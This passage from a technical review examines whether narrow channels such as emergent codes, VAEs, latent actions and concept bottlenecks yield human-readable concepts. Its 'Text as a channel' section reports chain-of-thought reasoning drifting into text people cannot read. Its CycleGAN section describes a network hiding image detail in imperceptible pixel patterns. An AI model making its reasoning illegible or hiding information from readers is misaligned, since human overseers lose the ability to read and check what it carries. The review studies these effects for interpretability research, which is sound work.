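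The basic version had two senders, one for each ball. In other versions, several senders divided up the frames of each video and sent separate messages. The table shows how many training runs produced a compositional code and how often the receiver was right about combinations of properties that had not appeared in training.

| Senders | Symbols per ball | Compositional runs | Accuracy on new combinations |
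|---|---|---|---|
| Two, one for each ball | 2 | 43 of 80 (54%) | 76.7% |
| Two, with longer messages | 4 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 87.1% |
| Three sharing each video | 6 | 20 of 20 | 98.1% |
| Four sharing each video | 8 | 80 of 80 | 98.3% |

Kaszyński concludes that the number of senders made the difference rather than the number of bits, and describes the version with longer messages as matching the bandwidth of four senders. But four senders used eight symbols per ball, twice as many as that version. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that extra bits alone made the difference, though this is unlikely because the longer messages made compositional codes less common.

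The compositional codes also passed a causal test. Kaszyński froze a sender and trained a new receiver to compare one ball's elasticity with the other ball's friction. Deleting a symbol that stood for a relevant property lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while deleting an irrelevant one lowered it by less than 3 points.

These results also depended on Kaszyński replacing all the receivers with untrained ones every 40 passes through the data, so the code had to be easy to learn. Without these replacements, only 20% of runs with two senders were compositional. Experiments in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) help explain why. New receivers learned compositional codes faster, with average correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 between learning speed and various measures of compositionality. Invented colour words benefited in a similar way from being learned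 by newcomers.

The code also depended on the task. When the receiver had to match photographs by category, the senders memorised a code for each category, and accuracy on new categories was 27.5%, barely above the 20% expected by chance.

In *CtD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) got perfectly compositional codes on several datasets by teaching concepts one at a time. The sender saw several targets that shared one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and had to communicate what they had in common. It then described new images by combining the words it had learned. But the researchers chose the shared properties and set the message length to match the number of concepts, so the human concepts came from the design of the game and the channel only had to preserve them.

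People can sometimes decipher a messier code. *Speaking Your Language* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a sender was given five neighbouring places in a longer sequence of numbers, with the target number hidden. The receiver was given the whole sequence and had to identify the target from a three-letter message. The researchers counted which parts of messages went with which numbers and positions, compiled a dictionary, and used it to write their own messages. The receiver identified the target from more than 78% of these. Some messages as a whole meant "the target comes first", while others combined a number with a direction, as in "one to the right of 9". The researchers were looking for numbers and positions, so their method would have been less useful for a code about something they had not thought of.

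### When the players already know a language

Language models already have words for colour, shape and size, which should make it easy for them to invent a compositional code. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.4-mini play the game with eight objects, each red or blue, a circle or a square, and small or large. The receiver chose from four candidates. The weights stayed fixed, so the models could build a code only by remembering earlier rounds. Some also kept a private notebook.

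Three symbols with two possible values each allow exactly eight messages. A perfect code could use one symbol for colour, one for shape and one for size, but accuracy averaged 54%, and runs either did fairly well or got stuck. A perfect code needed all eight messages, so if two objects ended up with the same message early on, the models had no spare one to use and rarely repaired the mistake. With 25 possible messages, models with notebooks reached 87%.

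Even then, most pairs settled on lookup tables, with one message for each object. In one of the clearest exceptions, the sender's notebook had separate letters for red, blue, circle, square and small, but the receiver still kept a list of whole messages. The study used a single small model and few runs, so its exact numbers may not generalise, but it does show that a model can know the human concepts without building its code from them.

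### Text as a channel

A reasoning language model also passes information to itself by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and reading them back as it continues. Each token carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the activations that produced it. Later generation steps can also read some of the activations from earlier ones, so the text is not the only route for information. But only the chosen token passes from the last layer of one generation step to the first layer of the next.

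This code starts out as human language, because the model first learned to predict text that people wrote. Later training can change it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model gets a reward if its final answer is correct, whatever the reasoning looks like. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analysed what this allows. They define a model's language drift as the average, over prompts, of

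D[human text ‖ model text]

where D measures how badly the model's probabilities predict what people would write, including both the reasoning and the answer. They proved that training on final answers alone sets no upper limit on drift. Training on written examples does set one, because the model has to keep predicting those examples.

Sullivan and Koller also proved that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. Suppose people would give a certain wrong answer 1% of the time. As the model's probability of giving that answer approaches zero, D grows without limit, even if all the reasoning is in plain English. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the best reasoning must become unreadable. But they argue that if the same reasoning leads people to a wrong answer and a model to the right one,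 its words must have changed meaning.

Researchers have documented drift in practice. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model trained by reinforcement learning, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 that included "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" shortly before "Now final code steps". A 2026 study by Panfilov and colleagues, which Sullivan and Koller cite, also found text in frontier models' reasoning that people could not read. A milder example from 2026 is the prose style that users call "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models. An online translator turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." The style is odd but learnable, though this example may not come from reasoning text.

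Some of the strange text seems to be useful. Sullivan and Koller note that penalizing DeepSeek-R1-Zero for mixing languages made it more readable but less accurate, and that in a 2025 study by Jose, models performed considerably worse when illegible passages were removed from their reasoning. However, *Logic-RL* (2025) found that mixing languages was associated with worse reasoning. Bilingual people also switch languages, so mixing is weak evidence of an unfamiliar encoding. Sullivan and Koller also cite better evidence from Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text until people could not read it, and found that models could still use it nearly as well.

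In Sullivan and Koller's own experiments, drift appeared when models had to learn something new, but not when training only brought out what they could already do. One small model trained on school maths problems wrote about the cost of a dog when the relevant quantity was the cost of grooming it. Runs that started from the same model and used the same problems drifted in different ways, so at least part of the change was an accident of training rather than a reflection of the problems' structure.

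## Bottlenecks trained without concept labels

Designers sometimes build a narrow channel into a single network. The parts of the network before and after the channel train together, like the senders and receivers in communication games, without labels that specify which concepts the channel should carry. Many designers have hoped that narrowness alone would produce human-interpretable concepts.

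### The β-VAE

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to the code and penalises each activation for carrying information, as in the variational version of the IB objective. The β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a number β, so training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β D[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)]

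The first term measures how well the second half of the network rebuilds the image x from the code z. The second term is the penalty, where D measures how much the code for x differs from pure noise. With β at 1 this is an ordinary VAE, and a larger β limits the code to fewer bits. The network learns to reproduce the image itself, so training needs no human labels.

Researchers hoped that pressure to save bits would produce a disentangled code, in which each activation tracks one factor of variation, such as shape or colour, and ignores the others. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, using images of a blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four activations, while a β-VAE with β at 150 used two.

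Their proposed explanation is that a network that can pass very few bits should use them for whatever most improves the rebuilt image. For white shapes on a black background this is position, because a shape drawn a few pixels out of place matches the original badly. As more bits become available, the network encodes position more precisely, until encoding another factor, such as size, would improve the image more. Different factors therefore need different amounts of precision. Each activation has its own independent noise, so the network can give two factors different precision only by putting them on different activations.

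To test part of this, Burgess and colleagues trained a simplified model while gradually raising the number of bits it could use.

| Bits allowed | What the rebuilt images showed correctly |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | Position |
| 10.5 | Position and size |
| 22 | Position, size and shape |
| 34 | Position, size, shape and rotation |

The model received the true factors as separate inputs, so the experiment shows when each factor becomes worth sending but not whether a network would separate them by itself. The order also reflects pixel error rather than what people care about; most people would probably mention the shape first.

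The explanation doesn't cover factors that need equal precision. While the model encoded only position, it always split its bits equally between horizontal and vertical position. A network in that situation could just as well use two diagonal axes. Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure to give similar images similar codes would not stop the axes from rotating.

### Why images alone cannot fix the axes

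Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that every method that learns only from unlabelled data faces this problem. The simplest case has two independent factors that both follow the standard bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Suppose that each image shows a disc, and that s and b are its size and brightness on suitable scales. Now define two other quantities:

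u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

The probability of any combination of s and b depends only on s² + b². Squaring and adding the new quantities gives

u² + v² = (s² + 2sb + b² + s² − 2sb + b²)/2 = s² + b²

So u and v also follow the standard bell curve and are independent of each other. Drawing u and v first and then calculating each disc's size and brightness from them would produce exactly the same images equally often. One code has separate activations for size and brightness, while the other has one activation that is high for large, bright discs and another that is high for large, dim ones. No number of images can show which pair of factors is the real one, and rotating the axes by other angles gives more possible pairs.

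If the two activations have equal noise, the β-VAE's penalty doesn't favor one rotation of them over another either. It depends on their means only through μ₁² + μ₂², which rotation leaves unchanged.

The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors that vary continuously. You can build a mixed code for non-Gaussian factors by stretching the scale of each one until its distribution is Gaussian, rotating them, and then undoing the stretching. Every activation in the new code depends on every factor, but the data look the same.

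Real data might still have structure that helps, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models. They used six methods, including the β-VAE, on seven image datasets, with 50 random starting points for each setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point.

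Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels. Settings that had worked on one set of images did at least as well as randomly chosen settings on another set only 59% of the time. A readable code can therefore appear by luck, but only someone who already knows the factors can recognise it. Even then, different scores don't always identify the same codes as disentangled (*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2020).

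### Assumptions that rule out rotation

Factors are identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one answer, apart from the factors' order and scale. This holds when the data are weighted sums of independent, non-Gaussian factors. For example, two independent factors that vary evenly between fixed limits fill a square, and rotating the square moves its corners, so the rotation can be detected. But a network that computes nonlinear functions can bend the rotated square to fill the original one, so assuming independent, non-Gaussian factors isn't enough for most networks.

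Locatello and colleagues suggest three sources of extra information: interaction with the environment, known groups of examples, and order in time. Suppose a researcher supplies pairs of images in which the disc has the same size but a different brightness. Within each pair, s stays the same but u and v both change, so a network can tell the two codes apart. The researcher doesn't have to name "size" but does have to choose what the images in each pair share. A video in which the disc's brightness flickered while its size changed slowly could give a similar clue without that choice.

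Other results restrict how the factors produce the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that the factors are independent and that small changes in different factors alter the data in perpendicular directions. The impossibility theorem applies only without such assumptions, although the paper presents its result as a direct challenge to it. In the simplest case, the paper's condition reduces to the one for weighted sums, so the discs with Gaussian size and brightness would still be ambiguous. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) assumes that the factors affect the data through independent mechanisms, but the factors themselves can be statistically dependent.

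All these results concern the factors that generated the data, which need not be human concepts. The two coincide in most of the test images because researchers generated those images from a list of named factors, but nobody has such a list for ordinary photographs.

### How width decides whether slots hold objects

A slot model divides an image among several small codes, called slots. For each slot, it also produces a mask that determines which part of the image the slot has to rebuild. Ideally, each slot encodes one object.

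Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2020), in *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models*, argued that slots hold objects because no single slot can rebuild a whole scene. They tested this by varying the width of the slots, meaning the number of activations in each, in GENESIS, a model they trained on simple computer-generated scenes. In one version, slots held object-like parts only within a small range of widths. With wider slots, the model put the entire image into one slot and often rebuilt it well, but did not separate it into objects. With very narrow slots, both the rebuilt images and the division into objects got worse.

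GENESIS's original design divided scenes into objects using anywhere from 1 to 256 activations per slot. It used a weaker decoder, the part that turns a slot's code back into pixels. When the researchers trained this decoder on whole images, increasing the code beyond 32 activations did not reduce its errors. The decoder's weakness therefore prevented one slot from encoding the whole scene, and the number of activations would have been a misleading measure of how narrow the channel was.

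The method relies on simple scenes, where the pixels that are easy to encode together in one slot usually form an object. Engelcke and colleagues expected trouble in real rooms, where a wall may be a single colour while the furniture has complicated textures. *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures* (2022) describes one way the division can fail, in which a slot takes small clusters of similarly coloured pixels from several objects and each object is spread over several slots.

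### Actions and distractions in video

Latent action models have a narrow channel between one video frame and the next. One is part of Genie, a model that generates playable worlds, which Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained on 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games. An encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and picks one of eight codes. A decoder uses the frames so far and the code to predict the next frame. The code can therefore carry at most 3 bits per frame about whatever the earlier frames don't reveal.

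The videos came without any record of which buttons the players had pressed. After training, people could choose the codes themselves, and each code had a consistent effect across different scenes. Bruce and colleagues compare learning what each code does to learning the buttons on a new controller. In a smaller version trained on videos of robot arms, three of the codes meant "down", "up" and "left".

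They also used the codes to label expert play in CoinRun, a game that was almost certainly not in Genie's training data, and trained an agent to predict those codes. With only 200 expert examples to translate the codes into real actions, the agent did as well as one trained on the real actions.

Genie provides some of the best evidence for the conjecture, but its data were unusually favorable to it. In a platform game, the player's choices cause much of the change that earlier frames can't predict, and people designed the controls. Genie's designers also limited it to eight codes, partly so that people could play with it.

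In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained similar models on videos of simulated bodies that ran, walked or hopped. They added moving backgrounds, camera shake and changes in the body's colour to some of the videos. These distractors made it much harder to recover the real actions from the codes. Replacing the fixed list of codes with unrestricted numbers helped a lot in clean videos but hardly at all in videos with distractors.

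In the videos with distractors, widening the code from 128 numbers to 8,192 made it about 2.5 times better at predicting the real actions. Nikulin and colleagues reason that an unsupervised model can't tell actions from distractions, so the best hope is a code that holds both. The actions can then be decoded, but the code also holds much that is unrelated to them. This result counts against the conjecture, because the wider channel made the human concept easier to find. Labels helped more than widening the code did. When the researchers used real actions for 2.5% of the data while training the model, the agents' performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average.

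Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, explain the problem with a linear model. The next frame o′ is the current frame o plus the effect of the action, q, and all other movement, ε:

o′ = o + q + ε

If neither the change caused by actions (q) nor the change caused by other movement (ε) depends on the current frame, the best code with k numbers keeps the k directions in which q + ε varies most, whatever causes the variation. Zhang and colleagues simulated actions with eight dimensions. When the other movement was half as strong as the actions, an eight-number code captured the actions. When it was twice as strong, the code captured it before the actions, and no choice of width excluded it. Training with action labels for 1% of the data fixed this problem.

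The same analysis shows that a code can omit an action because it is too predictable. If an expert always turns left at a certain wall, the decoder can learn to predict the turn from the current frame, so the turn doesn't need to be in the code. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend videos in which people or robots act more randomly.

A code can also carry the appearance of the next frame. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, tested this on the latent action model LAPA, using pairs of videos in which different robot arms performed the same action. They gave the encoder the current frame from one video and the next frame from the other. Besides the code, the decoder received only the frame showing the first arm, but the arm in its prediction looked like the second. If the code had carried only the action, the prediction would have shown the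 first arm.

Researchers can reduce the problem by telling the model which part of the image matters. In *Segment to Focus* (2026), masking out the distractors let a small code match real actions as well as a 256-number code did without the mask. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) studies everyday video, where there is no common body to control, and reports codes that mainly describe change at a particular place relative to the camera. A person could probably learn to use these codes, but they are lower-level than concepts like "pick up the cup".

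No single bottleneck width suits every frame, because some changes between frames are much more complicated than others. In *FlexLAM*, Yoshimoto, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to produce codes that still work when cut short, which encourages it to put the most useful information first. It did better than separate models with code lengths fixed at 4, 16 and 64 tokens. The model still needed some labels to turn its codes into actions.

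### Word-like chunks

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduces H-Net, a language model that reads text as individual bytes, which for English are mostly single letters and spaces. A small encoder processes every byte, and a router compares the activations at neighbouring positions. Where they differ enough, the router marks the start of a new chunk. Only the activations at the starts of chunks go on to the main network.

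H-Net was trained without word labels, but it put most of its boundaries at spaces. A version with two rounds of chunking also grouped words into phrases, including "the backbone" and "such as". When the researchers removed the spaces from a passage, this version still often split it between words.

The designers gave the method some help by setting a target average chunk length and building the router to look for sudden changes, where they expected meaningful boundaries. Their evidence also comes from a few illustrated passages. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) shows the standard method splitting "checking" into "ch" and "ecking", and "model" into three chunks. That paper promotes a rival method, so its writers had a reason to choose unflattering examples, but the examples do show that the chunks are not always words.

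H-Net may find words because they begin where text becomes hard to predict. *SOMBRERO* (2026) explains that starting a chunk at a space gives the model extra computation for predicting the first letter of the next word. Hwang and colleagues similarly note that the rest of a word is easy to predict once its first few letters are known.

These boundaries show how H-Net divides text, but not what the activations for each chunk represent. A direct connection also carries fine detail from the encoder to the decoder, bypassing the main network, so the narrow part does not have to hold everything the model needs.

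### A narrow point near the input

In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise objects in photographs, with a bottleneck close to the input. They gave the first few layers, which represented the retina, very few output channels to imitate the optic nerve, which has far fewer fibres than the eye has light-sensitive cells.

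The narrow layer learned centre-surround filters, which respond to a bright spot with darker surroundings or the reverse. Cells in real retinas respond the same way. Later layers responded to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. Without the narrow layer, edge filters also appeared in the part of the network that modelled the retina.

People can easily understand a bright spot on a dark background, but it is a much simpler concept than "dog" or "lorry", even though the network's task was to name objects. The layers before the bottleneck could not do enough computation to recognise objects, so the bottleneck could not carry those concepts. Genie's channel, by contrast, came after a large network that had already compared whole frames.

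The retina's output also depended on how many layers followed the bottleneck. It was a fairly faithful summary of the image when many later layers could interpret it, but the retina extracted more specialised features when there were few. A narrow channel is therefore more likely to carry high-level concepts if the network does most of its processing before that channel.

### Detail hidden in a map

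CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) used it to train one network to turn aerial photographs into street maps and another to turn maps into photographs. Training required the maps to look like real maps and the second network to recover the original photograph from the map.

A street map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the original photograph. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, but the second network reproduced the dots exactly. The first network had encoded the missing detail in the map as tiny variations between neighbouring pixels.

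Chu and colleagues made this pattern visible by increasing the contrast within small areas of the map. They then added noise to the maps. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint for people to notice, damaged the rebuilt photographs almost as much as stronger noise. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also damaged them. Smoother noise, spread over several pixels, had little effect. The second network apparently got most of its detail from the faint pattern rather than from the visible roads and buildings.

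The map's pixels could carry far more information than its simple visible content, so it was a wider bottleneck than it appeared. The task rewarded the networks for using this extra capacity, because a readable map alone was not enough to complete it. A person could therefore correctly identify a road in the map and still miss much of the information it carried. Chu and colleagues suggest that preventing the networks from hiding information might force them to learn more meaningful correspondences. The noise in a VAE's code should make such hiding harder, because it erases faint signals during training.

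### Bottlenecks on named inputs

*The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems* (2022) gets readable results by compressing each component of the input, Xᵢ, into its own code, Uᵢ, instead of compressing the whole input into one code. The network predicts the target from all the codes together. Training limits the total number of bits in the codes, so the network has to learn how to divide them among the components.

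Suppose a network predicts the price of a house from its floor area, age and distance to a station. If it uses two bits for area, half a bit for age and none for distance, a person can see which facts it uses and how precisely. The code for area may be hard to read, but it contains no information about the house beyond its area. *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning* (2023) applies the method to a circuit whose inputs are all 0 or 1, and identifies the groups of inputs that carry the most information about the output.

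The method's results are readable because someone has already divided the input into named parts. If the parts were the pixels of a photograph, the method would measure how many bits the network took from each pixel, but a person would still have to work out what the picture showed.

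## Concept bottleneck models and leakage

People can specify which concepts a layer in the middle of a network should carry, just as they can name the parts of its input. A concept bottleneck model has one slot, usually a single activation, for each concept its designers chose, and it must compute its answer from those slots. If any bottleneck carries readable concepts, this one should, because training labels specify what each slot is for.

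### From photograph to attributes to species

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea for modern networks. One of its datasets has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as "wing is black". The first half of the network turns a photograph into a score for each attribute, and the second half predicts the species from those scores alone.

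Training uses two losses, one for errors about the species and one for errors about the attributes. Joint training adjusts both halves together to minimise

species loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

where λ sets how much the attributes matter. Sequential training fits the first half to the attribute labels, freezes it, and then fits the second half to the scores it produces. Independent training fits the second half to the true labels instead and connects the halves afterwards.

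The joint model named 80.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network, and got about 3% of the attributes wrong. When Koh and colleagues trained linear decoders to find the same attributes in the ordinary network, the decoders got 9% wrong. However, the labels were more uniform than real birds, because the researchers marked every crow as having black wings if more than half of the crows in the data had them.

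People can also correct a slot by hand, which researchers call an intervention. If the model scores a shadow as a black wing, a birdwatcher can change that score, and the second half of the model will predict the species again. In the joint and sequential bird models, the slot holds a number of any size, which a later function converts to a probability. No finite number gives a probability of exactly 1, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the slot's values in training to mean "yes" and the 5th to mean "no".

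Correcting the concepts made the bird models considerably more accurate. It also helped models that used ten clinical concepts to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. Correcting two concepts reduced their typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But one knee model, whose training had given the concepts very little weight, got slightly worse with corrections.

### How a slot passes an extra bit

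Leakage is information in a concept's slot that is not about that concept. Suppose that crows and ravens both have black wings and that nothing on the list of attributes separates them. The first half of the network can still score "wing is black" at 0.83 for a crow and 0.87 for a raven. Both scores mean "yes", so anyone checking the attribute would mark both as correct, but the slot has also passed an extra bit that the second half can use to tell the birds apart.

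The concept loss does little to prevent leakage. A score of 0.83 instead of 0.87 adds about 0.07 bits to the concept loss. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for their joint bird model, which reduces the penalty to 0.0007 bits. The extra bit encoded in the score could lower the species loss by up to 1 bit on photographs of crows and ravens.

The concept can then be decoded from the slot, but the slot also carries other information, and this affects corrections too. If a birdwatcher confirms that the wing is black by setting the slot to its standard value for "yes", this erases the information that distinguished a crow from a raven, and the model could name the wrong bird even though the wing is black.

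### Early evidence of leakage

Two papers found leakage within a year of the original model. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee models with just one concept slot each. If the slot held only its concept, the model could predict no better than the concept's true value would allow. Predictions from the true values had typical errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten slots.

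Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a score. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird, even in a model whose halves were trained independently. The researchers acknowledge that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this task. The tidied labels may also partly explain the result, since they assign the same attributes to every bird of a species, so a model can predict the wing pattern well by recognising the whole bird.

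Joint training encourages leakage from the first half of the model, but training the halves separately doesn't fully prevent it, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The right answer was always "no", so the labels contained no information. A second network could still use the scores to tell odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Each score depends on how far an image is from the network's dividing line between "yes" and "no", so it contains information about the image even when the right answer is always the same.

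Missing concepts made the problem worse. In another of their experiments, the task was to say whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had labelled slots for only two of them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875, while the jointly trained model scored 0.999. Each of its slots also carried information about the third number. Adding a third, unlabelled slot did not reliably move that information out of the other two.

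### Measuring the leak

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the slots Ĉ give about the answer Y when you already know the true concepts C:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

If a photograph's true attributes leave crow and raven equally likely, 1 bit of uncertainty remains. If the slot shows 0.83 for crows and 0.87 for ravens, its value removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit.

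Researchers estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the concepts and slots together. Makonnen and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage, and the estimates generally fell when they reduced it. Because the classifiers were imperfect, some estimates came out negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. A weak classifier could also miss information that the second half of the network can use.

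*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) scores leaked information about the answer separately from leaked information about other concepts. Information about other concepts would have leaked if, for example, the "wing is black" slot revealed more about the beak's shape than the true wing colour does.

A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both scores to four designs, and an energy-based model scored almost zero on each. Its slots held little leaked information because the model bypassed them and predicted the answer from the image. Such a model fails the test of causal use, so a leakage score needs to be read alongside the effect of changing the slots.

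### Giving each slot a real limit

The title of Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, states their diagnosis. The concept loss requires a slot to contain its concept, but nothing requires it to leave out everything else. In principle a slot could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the loss. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a third term to training, which penalises

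I(Z;X|C)

for each slot, where Z is the slot's value, X is the image and C is the slot's true concept. This is the test of exclusivity turned into a training objective.

The method adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every slot and gives each answer a fixed target, 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The penalty is half the squared distance between the slot's value before noise and its target. The variational information bottleneck has a similar penalty, but it pulls every activation towards zero. Here the target depends on the concept, so a slot can transmit the concept without penalty, and the penalty applies only to other information the slot carries.

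Suppose the network leaks information by using 2.8 for crows and 3.2 for ravens. The penalty is only about 0.03 bits, but the noise hides nearly all of the difference, so the slot carries only about 0.03 bits about which bird it is. To carry most of a bit, the network would need values of around 1 and 5, which would raise the penalty to 2.9 bits. A multiplier, γ, sets how heavily the penalty is weighted relative to the other two losses.

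Almudévar and colleagues tested this on MPI3D, a set of images of objects that vary in seven known ways. The task was to name an object's shape. The models had labels for the object's colour, its size, the camera height and the background colour, but not for the object's horizontal position. They had filtered the images so that these four concepts and the horizontal position together determined the shape. A model could therefore do well only by using information about the horizontal position, which had no slot in the bottleneck.

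To measure leakage, they trained classifiers to predict the horizontal position, first from the true concepts alone and then from the concepts and the slots together. The table gives the share of the uncertainty that the slots removed. It also covers CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The models there had slots for 64 attributes, and the researchers looked for information about 79 others. The ordinary network has no concept slots, so its figures are for a layer in the same position.

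| Model | Non-concept information kept, MPI3D | Task accuracy, MPI3D | Non-concept information kept, CIFAR-10 | Task accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Concept embedding | 43.2% | 100.0% | 27.2% | 73.1% |
| Binary slots, predicted in sequence | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 68.9% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
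| Minimal, medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

On MPI3D, the standard concept bottleneck kept most of the information beyond its four concepts that the ordinary network did. The strongest penalty removed all of this information, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The four concepts alone could not solve the task, so the earlier accuracy had depended on information that the bottleneck was not supposed to contain.

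A concept embedding model gives each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score. This helps the model stay accurate when the set of concepts is incomplete, but it also lets each concept's list hold far more information than a single score could. Parisini and colleagues say that these models leak information about the answer by design. On both datasets in the table, the models kept more outside information than the ordinary network did.

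The standard concept bottleneck's slots also held information about an object's vertical position, which had no bearing on the answer. Knowing the slots' values removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about that position. Every version of the minimal model reduced this to zero. The argument from natural abstractions assumes that training keeps channels as small as possible, but here training did so only when the designers added a penalty.

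The penalty was much less effective on CIFAR-10, where even the strictest version kept 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues say that complete removal is difficult for highly varied images and may depend on the network's capacity. Uncertainty about the concepts is another likely reason. The models identified the MPI3D concepts perfectly but got about 15% of the CIFAR-10 attributes wrong. If a photograph makes an attribute 83% likely to be present, the value with the lowest expected penalty is 0.83 × 3 − 0.17 × 3, or about 2. At 87%, it is about 2.2. The slot's value therefore still reflects the network's confidence, which can depend on other things in the photograph.

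Making the slots cleaner reduced concept accuracy only slightly. On the bird photographs, the strongest penalty lowered it from 96.3% to 95.8%. The minimal models with weak and medium penalties benefited most from corrections, whereas correcting many concepts could increase the standard model's errors.

### Fewer bits in total, and binary slots

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises all information the slots hold about the image, including information about the concepts, while the other losses reward keeping information about the concepts and the answer. It measures leakage with an impurity score, which rises when slots reveal more about one another's concepts than the true labels do. For a jointly trained bird model, the penalty reduced this score from 4.7 to 2.0 and raised species accuracy from 70.8% to about 72.7%.

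This penalty made the slots cleaner without the loss of accuracy seen on MPI3D. The bird models had the full set of attributes, which distinguish the species fairly well, so they needed less information beyond those attributes. When the researchers removed the most useful half of the attributes, the impurity score rose to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.3 with it. Removing the attributes increased leakage far more than the penalty reduced it. The gains in accuracy also varied, and the penalty made little difference on a set of animal photographs.

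The most awkward result for the conjecture is that the plain concept bottleneck leaked more than the versions with the penalty, even though, by the paper's estimates, it compressed the image more. It held less information in total, but more of it was in slots where it did not belong. Estimates of mutual information in networks depend heavily on the method, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the impurity scores. Still, the comparison suggests that counting the bits at a boundary would not tell us how cleanly the boundary separates concepts.

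Another way to limit a slot is to allow only 0 or 1. A binary slot can't distinguish 0.83 from 0.87, however little noise there is. In the bird models, this reduced leakage surprisingly little. With joint training, binary slots had an impurity score of 4.3 and a species accuracy of 65.0%, compared with 4.7 and 70.8% for graded slots. Adding the information penalty to the binary model lowered its impurity to 2.6.

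Binary slots can still leak information when their values are wrong. If the model reports a black wing on certain brown birds, its second half can use that false "yes" to recognise them. Each slot carries at most one bit, but 112 of them can carry up to 112 bits. Naming one of 200 species takes fewer than 8, so the slots together leave plenty of room for other information.

Even correct answers can carry more information than their designers intended. Mahinpei and colleagues made meaningless concepts by dividing the space of possible images with random planes. The true yes-or-no answers for 100 of these concepts were enough to tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time, and using a network's graded scores for the same concepts raised this to 92%. A set of answers can therefore be very useful for a task even if none of the questions mean anything to a person.

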